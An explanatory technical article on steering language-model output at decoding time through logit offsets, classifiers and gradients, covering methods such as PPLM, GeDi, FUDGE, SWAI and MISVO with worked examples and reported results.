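# Steering language models at decoding time through their output logits: gradients, focus vectors, model arithmetic and contrastive decoding

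## How a language model picks its next token and where steering can act

Decoding-time steering methods control what a language model writes by changing the scores used to pick each token. They can make the text show more or less of an attribute, such as a topic, a tone, a reading level or toxicity. The weights of the model being steered, called the base model, don't change, so turning the steering off restores the original behaviour.

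Around 2017 and 2018, researchers were already steering models through their output scores by adding bonuses for wanted words during decoding. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, noted that this often made the text less fluent, and instead used a small classifier to adjust the internal activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Two methods from 2021 returned to adjusting the output scores. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) takes the correction from a classifier that judges each candidate word, while *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) takes it from a pair of small models, one tuned on wanted text and one on unwanted text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version that uses word counts from labelled text and needs no trained helper model.

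Gradient steering and focus vectors, two methods usually grouped here, act inside the network and change the output scores only indirectly.

### From text to a token

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the network turns the text so far into one vector (a list of numbers) at the last position. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is that token's logit, or raw score.

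Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of token k. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

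Taking the log of the softmax formula gives log p(k) = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The last term is the same for every token, so a log-probability is a logit shifted by a constant. In the toy case the constant is 2.41 and the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Applying the softmax to these log-probabilities gives the same probabilities as before, because a constant added to every score cancels. This is why papers on steering can switch between logits and log-probabilities partway through a derivation.

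The decoder then picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. Neither is great for open-ended writing. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes greedy text as repetitive and sampled text as prone to drift off topic when a few unlucky draws accumulate. So most systems sample from an adjusted distribution. Temperature divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the toy probabilities sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and a T above 1 flattens them. Temperature never removes a token, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason for combining it with truncation. Top-k sampling truncates to the k most probable tokens. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities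 add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9.

The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the process to pick the next one. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Steering works at the token level because there are far too many complete texts to search for the best one that has the attribute. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that there are about 10^94 continuations of only 20 tokens. Generating many texts and discarding those without the attribute is correct in principle, but Yang and Klein point out that it can be very wasteful when the attribute is rare.

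### What adding to a logit does

A logit offset is a number added to a token's logit. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds of one token against another, which are the ratio of their probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, so the odds of C against A are exp(z_C − z_A). Adding d to C's logit changes the odds to exp(z_C + d − z_A), which is e^d times their previous value. The odds of C against B, or any other token without an offset, change by the same factor.

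Adding 1.5 to C's logit in the toy vocabulary makes the logits 2, 1 and 1.5 for A, B and C, and the probabilities 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307. The odds of C against A rise from 0.135 to 0.607, a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. A and B both lose some probability to C, but A is still 2.72 times as probable as B because neither of their logits changed.

C's own probability grew by a factor of only 3.4, though, because the exact rule applies to odds, not probabilities. The rule also holds for the odds of a token against all the others combined. *RATIO* (2026), a paper on compressed reasoning models, derives the log of those odds as the token's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other logits, so adding d to the token's logit raises its log-odds by exactly d. The effect on the probability depends on where the token started. With d = 1.5, a token at 0.001 rises to about 0.0045 and will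 still hardly ever appear, while a token at 0.5 rises to 0.82. The same steering strength can therefore have almost no visible effect at one position in a sentence and largely determine the token at the next.

For a sense of realistic sizes, An and colleagues add the same constant to the logit of every favoured token. On a reading-level test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was highest when the constant was 1.5.

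You can also invert the rule to find the offset that multiplies a token's probability by a chosen ratio R. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) derives this offset in closed form. Up to a constant that the softmax ignores, it is T × log(R/s), where s is the factor that multiplies every untouched token's probability to keep the total at 1. Tripling C from 0.090 to 0.270 multiplies the other probabilities by s = 0.80, so the offset at T = 1 is log(3/0.80), about 1.32.

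The T in that formula complicates steering in practice. If the sampler divides by the temperature after adding the offset, an offset of 1.5 at T = 0.5 acts like 3 and multiplies the odds by 20. The order of truncation and offset matters even more. Suppose the sampler keeps the top two tokens. If it truncates first, C is removed, and no finite offset can restore it. If it adds the offset first, C overtakes B, the sampler drops B, and C ends up with a probability of 0.38. Liu and colleagues truncate first so that their correction can't restore a token that the base model gives a very low probability.

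Many steering methods compute the offset from a pair of models. Liu and colleagues add α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logits, where z⁺ are the logits of a model tuned on wanted text, z⁻ are those of a model tuned on unwanted text, and α is the steering strength. By the odds rule, this multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the two models' probabilities for that token, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 2, their setting for reducing toxicity, if the wanted-text model gives a token three times the probability that the unwanted-text model does, the token's probability is multiplied by nine before rescaling.

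### Splitting the target into two parts

So far the offset could be any number. There is a standard argument for what it should be.

The goal is to write text that has attribute a, which means drawing from p(text | a), the probability of a text given the attribute. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

p(text | a) = p(text) × p(a | text) / p(a)

The term p(a) is the overall chance that a text has the attribute. It is the same for every text, so p(text | a) is proportional to p(text) × p(a | text). The base model already supplies p(text), and a classifier can supply p(a | text). Only the classifier needs training, and it can be small. Dathathri and colleagues' learned classifiers had around a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million for the GPT-2 model they steered.

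Yang and Klein apply the same rule one token at a time:

p(next | so far, a) ∝ p(next | so far) × p(a | so far + next)

Taking logs turns the product into a sum. The base model's log-probability equals its logit up to a constant, so the log of the classifier's probability is the logit offset. Suppose a classifier estimates that the text will end up with the attribute with probability 0.10 after token A, 0.10 after B and 0.448 after C. The log of 0.448/0.10 is 1.5, so C's logit rises by 1.5 relative to the other two, and the steered probabilities are again 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307.

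The sum form also avoids the numerical problems of multiplying many small probabilities. It can handle several attributes by adding a term for each, provided the attributes are independent of each other given the text. Multiplying the classifier's term by a steering strength λ is an obvious way to turn the control up or down, but it has no Bayesian justification, because p(a | text) raised to the power λ is no longer the probability of the attribute. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) criticize this scaling in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, and Yang and Klein choose not to use it. Most other methods use it anyway and tune λ by experiment.

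### Gradients, cached keys and values, and encoders

Logs help differently in the methods that act inside the network. A gradient lists how much an output of the network would change if each number feeding into it changed slightly. Computing one takes a forward pass, which runs the network, and then a backward pass, which traces the output back to those numbers. Since the log of the target is a sum, its gradient is also a sum. One term points toward text that is likely under the base model and the other toward text that the classifier scores highly, while log p(a) drops out because it is constant. Moving the internal numbers a little along this gradient raises the target a little.

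Dathathri and colleagues steer the model by changing its key-value cache. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at each layer. When the model processes a new token, it compares a query vector with all the earlier keys, and the better a key matches, the more its value contributes. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache is also the only route by which earlier text affects later predictions, which makes it a natural place to intervene. After shifting the cached vectors, the method runs the network forward again to get new logits, so the logit offsets are computed from the altered cache rather than chosen directly.

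Focus vectors need an encoder-decoder model. GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral are all decoders, in which a single network handles the prompt and the output as one sequence (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In an encoder-decoder model, such as a typical translation system, the encoder turns the input into embeddings, one vector per input token, and the decoder draws on those embeddings through cross-attention as it writes the output. Ji, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Focus of Pretrained Language Generation Models*, rescale and shift the embeddings at every encoder layer, one way for sentences the user has highlighted and another way for the rest. This changes the embeddings the decoder receives, and therefore its logits.

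### KL divergence and perplexity

Steering too hard ruins the text, so the methods need some way to express how far they have moved from the base model. The usual choice is the KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. In the toy example, the divergence of the steered distribution from the original is 0.188, while the divergence of the original from the steered distribution is 0.138. Because the order matters, it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

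Dathathri and colleagues add a KL penalty to their gradient steps to keep the text fluent. Dekoninck and colleagues build their whole method on KL divergence. They look for the distribution that minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from several others. This distribution is the softmax of a weighted average of the others' log-probabilities.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, find the logits that maximize a reward for good text minus a KL penalty for straying from the base model. These are the base model's logits plus a correction for each token. When the reward only checks whether the finished answer is correct, the correction is the log of the probability that the answer will be correct if that token comes next. This is the Bayes split again, and reaching it from a different starting point is some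 reason to think it's the right target.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. To compute it, you average the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, flip the sign and exponentiate. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Steering papers use perplexity as a proxy for fluency, usually scoring the output with a separate model. For example, Liu and colleagues steer GPT-2 Large and score its output with the larger GPT-2 XL.

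Perplexity is a rough stand-in for fluency. Yang and Klein had a GPT model score second lines for Shakespeare's closing couplets. The unsteered GPT-2 lines averaged a perplexity of 44, and Shakespeare's own averaged 334. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is very predictable. A big jump in perplexity after steering is a good reason to read the output, but low perplexity alone is weak evidence that the text is fluent.

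### Where each method acts

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) runs one model with and without a piece of context and amplifies the difference, which is a prompt contrast. Contrastive decoding (Li and colleagues) favours tokens that are more probable under a large model (the expert) than under a small one (the amateur). Model arithmetic (Dekoninck and colleagues) combines models, prompts and classifiers in one formula.

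| Method | Example | What it changes | How the logits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steering | Dathathri and colleagues | Cached keys and values | Indirectly, through another forward pass |
| Focus vectors | Ji and colleagues | Encoder embeddings | Indirectly, through the encoder and then the decoder |
| Classifier reweighting | Yang and Klein | Logits | Adds the log of the classifier's probability |
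| Prompt contrast | He and colleagues | Logits | Adds a multiple of the difference between two prompts |
| Contrastive decoding | Li and colleagues | Logits | Subtracts the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's |
| Differences between tuned models | Liu and colleagues | Logits | Adds a multiple of the difference between two models |
| Model arithmetic | Dekoninck and colleagues | Logits | Combines log-probabilities with chosen weights |

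Only the methods that change the logits themselves, from classifier reweighting down, add logit offsets directly. For these the odds rule tells you exactly what a given offset will do at a given step. For gradient steering and focus vectors you have to run the network and see. (Gradient steering does finish by blending its new distribution with the original one, but the blending pulls the text back toward the base model. The steering happens in the cache.)

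The more familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour act on something other than the logits. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering vectors change the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. Fine-tuning is hard to undo. Prompting is easy to do and undo, but it has no setting for strength, and Dekoninck and colleagues point out that telling a model not to mention cats may make it more likely to mention them.

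Steering vectors are the technique closest to logit methods, and people do confuse the two. A steering vector s, multiplied by a strength c, is added to the activations h at some layer, so that h becomes h + c·s (notation from Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, 2025). The change passes through the remaining layers and reaches the logits only at the final multiplication by the token vectors, as the formulas in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) show. Gradient steering belongs to the same family, and An and colleagues classify it that way, but it computes a new change from the classifier at every token, whereas a steering vector normally stays the same throughout.

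## Steering with a word list or classifier, by reweighting tokens or following gradients

### Fixed bonuses for listed words

The simplest way to steer toward a topic, called weighted decoding, is to list words about it and add a fixed offset to their logits at every step. As a baseline for their gradient method, Dathathri and colleagues built a version that multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11 and then samples from the top five tokens. By the odds rule, multiplying by 11 is the same as adding log 11, or about 2.4, to the logit.

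The offset is the same whether or not the word fits the context. If "galaxy" has a probability of 0.00001 halfway through a sentence about potatoes, an offset of 2.4 raises it to about 0.0001, and the word is still very unlikely to appear. Once the text has mentioned a galaxy, the word becomes plausible, and the same offset can make it the most likely next word. The text therefore tends to keep repeating words from the list. Yang and Klein tuned the size of the offset in their own version and still got text that often just repeated the listed words. Human raters gave it 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

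### SWAI: a word list computed from labelled text

Some attributes, such as reading level, are hard to capture in a hand-made list. An and colleagues compute the list instead, in a method they call SWAI. It needs text with class labels, for example news articles that exist in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. For each token, SWAI compares the log-odds of seeing it in the target class with the log-odds of seeing it in the other classes:

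s = log[(c₁ + a) / (N₁ + a₀ − c₁ − a)] − log[(c₂ + a) / (N₂ + a₀ − c₂ − a)]

Here c₁ is the token's count in the target class and c₂ its count in all the other classes together. N₁ and N₂ are the total token counts. The smoothing term a is 1% of the token's combined count (with a floor of 0.01), and a₀ is the sum of a over the vocabulary. SWAI then divides by the estimated standard error:

z = s / √(1/(c₁ + a) + 1/(c₂ + a))

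Suppose the target class has 100,000 tokens and the others have 200,000. A word that occurs 60 times in the target class and 40 times elsewhere gets s = 1.08 and z = 5.3. A word that occurs 6 times in the target class and 4 times elsewhere gets the same s, but its z is only 1.7, because ten occurrences are much weaker evidence than a hundred.

At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens, ranks them by z-score, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest. The z-scores determine which tokens get the bonus, but not its size. A token outside those 100 gets no bonus, however high its z-score, which keeps out words that make no sense in context.

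Many of the top tokens in the tables are ordinary words, such as "people", "very" and "they" for elementary text and "being", "as" and "by" for advanced text. These words fit almost anywhere, so the bonus can raise the score of a plausible token at most steps.

An and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite articles at a given reading level. GPT-4o judged 84.5% of the outputs to be at the intended level with SWAI, compared with 37.1% with a prompt alone. The Llama models had no instruction tuning, so prompting was a weak baseline, and you can infer little from the gap about models that follow instructions well. The experiment also allowed longer outputs for the harder levels, which could have helped GPT-4o identify the level.

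Accuracy depended on the scores in the table. Shuffling them among tokens, with everything else the same, cut accuracy on the reading levels by 28 to 46 points. Steering toward elementary text with another level's table cut accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%. Three human annotators recognized the intended level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts.

SWAI reached 77.2% on politeness, against 68.8% for DExperts (which uses a pair of tuned models). But SWAI's perplexity was higher, at 25.9 against 15.6. The two were about even on toxicity. SWAI had slightly higher accuracy, at 78.3% against 76.9%, while DExperts had the higher F1 score, a measure that balances false alarms against misses.

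The toxicity table also shows the limits of counting words. Its top token for toxic text is "you", and "her", "women" and "black" all score highly. The non-toxic list has "government", "million" and "percent". Much of what the table captures seems to be the difference between people arguing and a news report. Whether a sentence containing "you" is an insult depends on the rest of the sentence, which the table has no information about.

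### GeDi: reweighting with a class-conditional model

A classifier can take context into account, but reweighting with one takes a lot of compute. You have to append each token in the vocabulary to the text so far and run the classifier on the result to find out how that token would affect the attribute.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a language model as the classifier. They fine-tune a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on labelled passages, each with a control code at the start that gives its class, such as positive or negative. This class-conditional model can then predict the next token under either code. Two forward passes, one per code, cover the whole vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns the two sets of predictions into the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class c if token x_t comes next:

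P(c | x_1…x_t) = P(c) P(x_1…x_t | c)^(α/t) / Σ_c′ P(c′) P(x_1…x_t | c′)^(α/t)

The sum covers the wanted and unwanted codes. The exponent contains a learned scale α and divides by the length t, which made the method more robust when texts varied in length. The steered distribution is

P_steered(x_t) ∝ P_LM(x_t) × P(c | x_1…x_t)^ω

where P_LM is the base model's probability and ω, which is greater than 1, is the steering strength. The logit offset is therefore ω × log P(c | x_1…x_t). GeDi also discards tokens with a low class probability, as long as the remaining tokens hold a set share of the steered probability. Any token whose class probability passes a fixed threshold stays in regardless.

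Comparing two codes cancels whatever they have in common. Suppose the class-conditional model was trained on movie reviews and gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.02 under both the positive and negative codes. The word then doesn't indicate sentiment, so it gets no advantage. Suppose also that "delightful" has a probability of 0.010 under the positive code and 0.002 under the negative one. Starting from even odds and ignoring length scaling, the probability of the positive class is 0.83 after "delightful" and 0.5 after "cinematic". With ω = 2, the odds of "delightful" against "cinematic" rise by a factor of (0.83/0.5)², or about 2.8.

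The results show this cancellation. Krause and colleagues continued 50 book openings with GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, steered by a guide they had trained on movie reviews. Annotators thought 2% of the positively steered texts looked like movie reviews, compared with 61% when the guide generated the text itself. On a five-point scale of positivity, unsteered text averaged 3.18. GeDi raised this to 3.65 when steering toward positive text and lowered it to 1.98 when steering toward negative text. The gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues got 3.53 and 2.62. With two annotations for each of 50 texts, the difference between the methods is too small to mean much for positive steering, but it is substantial for negative steering.

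GeDi also lowered GPT2-XL's average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale, with no loss of quality. Steering increased generation time only from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token.

### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

Yang and Klein keep an ordinary classifier and save time by scoring only the 200 most probable tokens. Their main idea is to train the classifier to estimate, from a partial text, the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. To do this, they cut each labelled text at every possible point and give each fragment the label of the complete text. During decoding, the log of the estimated probability is added to the token's logit.

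For topics they use a word list, but in a very different way from weighted decoding. The classifier estimates how likely each listed word is to appear at some later point, and the offset for a candidate token is

offset = (λ/N) Σ_j log P(w_j appears later | text so far + candidate)

where N is the number of listed words. On-topic text doesn't need to use the whole list, so the formula acts as if it needed a random λ of the words, with λ = 4 in the experiments. Suppose a candidate doubles the chance of every listed word appearing later, from 1% to 2%. Its offset goes up by 4 × log 2, or about 2.8, even if the candidate itself isn't on the list.

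In one sample about space, FUDGE wrote of "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" wasn't on the word list, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was. Similarly, in a poem, one line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" instead of going straight to "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth.

The couplet test is a good demonstration of combining classifiers, because a line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the previous line and end a sentence. FUDGE used one classifier for each requirement and added their log-probabilities. It passed a rule-based check on 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for either the unsteered model or the gradient method.

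FUDGE produced a modest gain in formality when it steered a Spanish–English translation model toward formal English. Average formality, measured as the probability a separate classifier assigned, rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. A separate model that rewrote the translations in a formal style raised formality to 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning.

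### PPLM: changing the cache along a gradient

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues uses gradients to change the cached keys and values instead of scoring candidates one at a time.

Its signal comes from an attribute model, which can take two forms. With a word list, log p(a | x) is simply the log of the total probability of the listed words at the next position:

log p(a | x) = log Σ_i p(w_i)

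PPLM's classifier is a single layer that predicts the attribute from the average of the network's final vectors over the text. The average includes the vector for the next token, which PPLM hasn't picked yet. Picking a token would block the gradient, because a discrete choice doesn't vary smoothly with the cache. So PPLM feeds the network a mixture of all the token embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities.

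For each new token, the procedure is:

1. Run the base model on the text so far to get the cache H and the original distribution p. Set the change to the cache, ΔH, to zero.
2. Compute log p(a | H + ΔH) and subtract 0.01 times the KL divergence between the altered and original distributions.
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient g of this quantity, and update ΔH ← ΔH + α g/‖g‖^γ, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length at each layer.
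4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. In practice PPLM makes 3 to 10 updates for each token.
5. Run the model forward with the altered cache to get a new distribution p̃.
6. Mix it with the original, p_final ∝ p̃^m × p^(1−m), with m between 0.8 and 0.95, and sample the next token from the top 10.

Step 6 mixes the logits by weighted average. If the altered cache raises a token's logit by 3 and m is 0.9, the mixed logit is 2.7 higher than the original.

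For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues made ten updates with α = 0.03 and γ = 1, so every update had the same length regardless of the gradient's size. For topics, they made three updates with α = 0.01 and γ = 1.5, and changed only the cached vectors of the last five tokens. They also divided by the largest gradient length so far instead of the current one, so the updates shrink at positions where a listed word is unlikely to fit, an adjustment that weighted decoding lacks.

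A small example shows how the gradient can affect words that aren't on the list. It changes only the final vector, not the cache, to keep the arithmetic short. The vocabulary has three tokens, each with a two-number vector, and "planet" is the only listed word. The final vector is h = (0, 2), and each logit is the dot product of h with the token's vector. The gradient of log p(planet) with respect to h is the vector for "planet" minus the probability-weighted average of all three vectors, which equals (0.69, −0.80). Moving h a distance of 1 in that direction gives the third column of numbers below. The last column shows the result of instead giving "planet" a fixed bonus of 1.08, which raises it to the same probability.

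| Token | Vector | Before | After gradient step | After fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planet (listed) | (1, 0) | 0.085 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| telescope | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.284 | 0.397 | 0.243 |
| recipe | (0, 1) | 0.631 | 0.388 | 0.542 |

The gradient step raises "telescope" along with "planet" because their vectors point in similar directions, whereas the fixed bonus lowers "telescope" and "recipe" by the same proportion.

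### What PPLM did with GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2. For topics, they combined seven word lists with 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", and generated three texts for each combination, or 420 texts per variant. For sentiment, they used 15 openings and generated 90 texts per variant. Three annotators compared pairs of texts for relevance and could also answer "both" or "neither". The majority answer decided each comparison. Annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

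Four variants separate the effect of the gradients from that of ranking. In ranking, the system generates ten texts, filters out repetitive ones and keeps those with the highest attribute score.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
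| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradients. For sentiment, ranking alone worked as well as gradients alone and kept the text fluent, while gradients alone lowered the fluency score by three quarters of a point. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone. One reason ranking helped more with sentiment is that GPT-2 often writes negative text without steering, so ten samples often include a good one. The selection was also stricter, since the sentiment runs kept only the best of ten samples, while the topic runs kept the best three.

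In a separate round of judging, weighted decoding scored 35.7% on topic and PPLM with ranking scored 47.8%. PPLM had scored 51.7% in the main round, so these percentages depend partly on what the annotators were comparing. Weighted decoding also varied widely by topic, scoring 63.3% on legal text but only 10.0% on space.

For sentiment, the weighted-decoding baseline multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's estimate, much as FUDGE does, and scored 18.9%, no better than the unsteered model. But it used PPLM's one-layer classifier, which was trained on complete sentences, and applied the classifier's estimate without strengthening it. The low score is therefore evidence against that classifier more than against reweighting in general.

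Dathathri and colleagues tested steering on ten adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that an attack program had optimized to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Of 500 continuations, 63.6% were toxic without steering and 4.6% with it. They also generated 50 texts for each of three ordinary prompts that name an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity went from 10% to 6%, from 12% to 4%, and from 8% to 10%, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The samples are too small to rule out a real benefit, but the adversarial figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much steering reduces toxicity on ordinary prompts.

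### Do gradients really bring in related words?

PPLM beat weighted decoding at controlling topic. Dathathri and colleagues argued that this was because changing the network's internal state also makes related words more likely, whereas reweighting the output only makes the listed words more likely. As evidence, they pointed to samples in which on-topic words appeared before any listed word did.

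Yang and Klein in effect tested this directly. For each listed word, they found the nearest neighbour in a standard set of word embeddings, excluding near-duplicates such as plurals. They then counted how many different words from this hidden list appeared in each text. The average was 0.22 for the unsteered model, 0.14 for weighted decoding, 0.48 for PPLM and 0.59 for FUDGE.

Half of the explanation is well supported, since PPLM without its ranking step more than doubled the use of related words, while a fixed bonus reduced it. The other half is not, because FUDGE changes only the output logits and did better than PPLM. The important difference seems to be how a method computes its offsets. A fixed bonus treats every unlisted word alike, while FUDGE can favour an unlisted word that tends to lead to a listed one.

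Because the test counts words in finished texts, it can't separate the effect of PPLM's gradient step from the model's tendency to stay on a topic. A model that has just written "planet" will tend to keep writing about space without further steering, which probably accounts for some of PPLM's related words. Human judges, who compared FUDGE with one other method at a time, also put FUDGE first. They marked 74% of its texts as on topic against 45% of PPLM's, and in the other comparison, 75% against 49% for weighted decoding. Weighted decoding came last on the hidden list but did about as well as PPLM with the judges, probably because repeating the listed words is enough to make a text look on topic.

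### Where PPLM runs into trouble

Cost is the most obvious problem. Every update takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole base model, and PPLM makes several for each token. With ten updates on GPT2-XL, Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token, about 52 times as long as unsteered generation and 33 times as long as GeDi. On the 420 topic texts, Yang and Klein needed a few hours for PPLM and 15 minutes for FUDGE. (Later work trained small adapters on PPLM's output so that the steering no longer needed gradients at run time.)

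PPLM also needs the model's weights and internal activations. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text or a few probabilities, so users can't compute gradients.

A more basic problem is that following a classifier's gradient can produce text that scores well without having the attribute. Image researchers call such cases adversarial or fooling examples. Dathathri and colleagues added the KL penalty and the mixing step to prevent them, but neither always works. When steered toward the topic of space, PPLM continued "The pizza" by describing a restaurant with "two additional space spaces, including space for an outdoor space space". The attribute model gave this a high score because "space" was on the word list.

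The step size α must also be chosen carefully. With the opening "The potato" and the topic of science, values up to 0.005 hardly changed the text, 0.01 to 0.04 gave passages about research, and 0.05 gave "experiment experiment experiment" until the end. The usable range varies. Odd pairings of opening and topic, such as a pizza and the military, needed an α of 0.02 or 0.03, but some texts about science had already collapsed into repetition at 0.03. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens fixed the repetition in the examples that Dathathri and colleagues show, presumably because the text is on topic by then and can continue without further updates.

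Finally, PPLM depends on what its small classifier can extract from the network's final vectors. Yang and Klein give this as the reason it failed on couplets. The classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, probably because that information isn't easy to extract from GPT-2's last layer. FUDGE's classifiers instead take the text itself as input.

### From single tokens to whole texts

PPLM generates one token at a time and can't go back to change an early word that turns out to be a mistake. Several later methods use gradients to revise the whole text at once. MuCoCo (2021) represents every position as a continuous mixture of tokens and adjusts all of them together to find text that is likely under the base model and meets a threshold for each attribute. COLD (2022) starts from a set of logits for every position and takes gradient steps with random noise added, a technique called Langevin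 dynamics. The noise makes the result a sample from the target distribution instead of a single best answer. MuCoLa (2022) keeps MuCoCo's thresholds but applies COLD's noisy gradient steps to token embeddings.

All three have to turn continuous values back into real tokens, and they still run gradients through the base model many times. They also need differentiable attribute models, which excludes checks such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests.

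### Steering just before the output layer

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements. Its method, MISVO, changes only the final vector h_t, which the output layer turns into logits. At position t it adds a steering vector u_t, so the model samples from softmax(W(h_t + u_t) + b), where the rows of W are the token vectors and b is a fixed bias. Each token's logit offset is therefore the dot product of its vector with u_t, as in the "planet" example above.

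MISVO finds these vectors separately for each prompt, by trial and error:

1. Set u_t to zero for every position.
2. Sample K complete responses and score each one with a reward R. This can be anything that returns a number, such as a model of human preferences or a set of unit tests.
3. For each position, compute g_t = (1/K) Σ_i (R_i − R̄_i) Wᵀ(e_i − p_i). Here R̄_i is the average reward of the other responses, p_i is the distribution that response i's token came from, and e_i has a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else.
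4. Update u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF_t u_t), with η = 0.1 and λ = 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then return the response with the highest reward from any round.

The term Wᵀ(e_i − p_i) is the direction that makes the chosen token more likely, the same gradient as in the "planet" example. The update makes a response's tokens more likely if the response did better than the others and less likely if it did worse. Computing the update doesn't require a backward pass through the rest of the network.

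The matrix F_t restrains the steering by penalizing a steering vector according to how much it alters the token probabilities, regardless of the vector's length. The matrix comes from an approximation to the KL divergence that is accurate for small changes. MISVO estimates F_t once, from the first batch of unsteered responses.

Oddly, each vector is tied to a position rather than a context. The vector for token 40 is the same whatever the first 39 tokens are, even though two responses may have completely different content by then.

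Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with two alternatives. Best-of-N samples from the unsteered model and keeps the response with the highest reward. AISP also steers the final vector, but it tries random changes and averages them according to their rewards. Each method got 256 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. The tasks were 500 prompts scored by a preference model and 120 programming problems scored by the share of unit tests passed. The programming figures for AISP are from the better of its two settings.

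| Model | Preference: best-of-N | AISP | MISVO | Code: best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The paper reports MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, but one of those is a tie with best-of-N on code. The gains on code are two to four points, and the standard deviation across three runs is as high as 2.7 points. On the preference task, the same model guided the search and graded the result, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that model's quirks.

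The evidence for the penalty is more persuasive. On 100 preference prompts with the smallest model, the KL divergence from the unsteered model, summed over each response's tokens, was 47.5 for MISVO, 162.2 for the same method without a penalty and 303.9 for AISP. MISVO also had the highest average reward, 9.60 against about 9.3 for the other two. Penalizing the plain length of the steering vectors kept the divergence below 1, but the reward dropped to 8.39, lower than the 8.89 from best-of-N. At least in this setup, then, a penalty was worthwhile only when it targeted the changes that affect the output.

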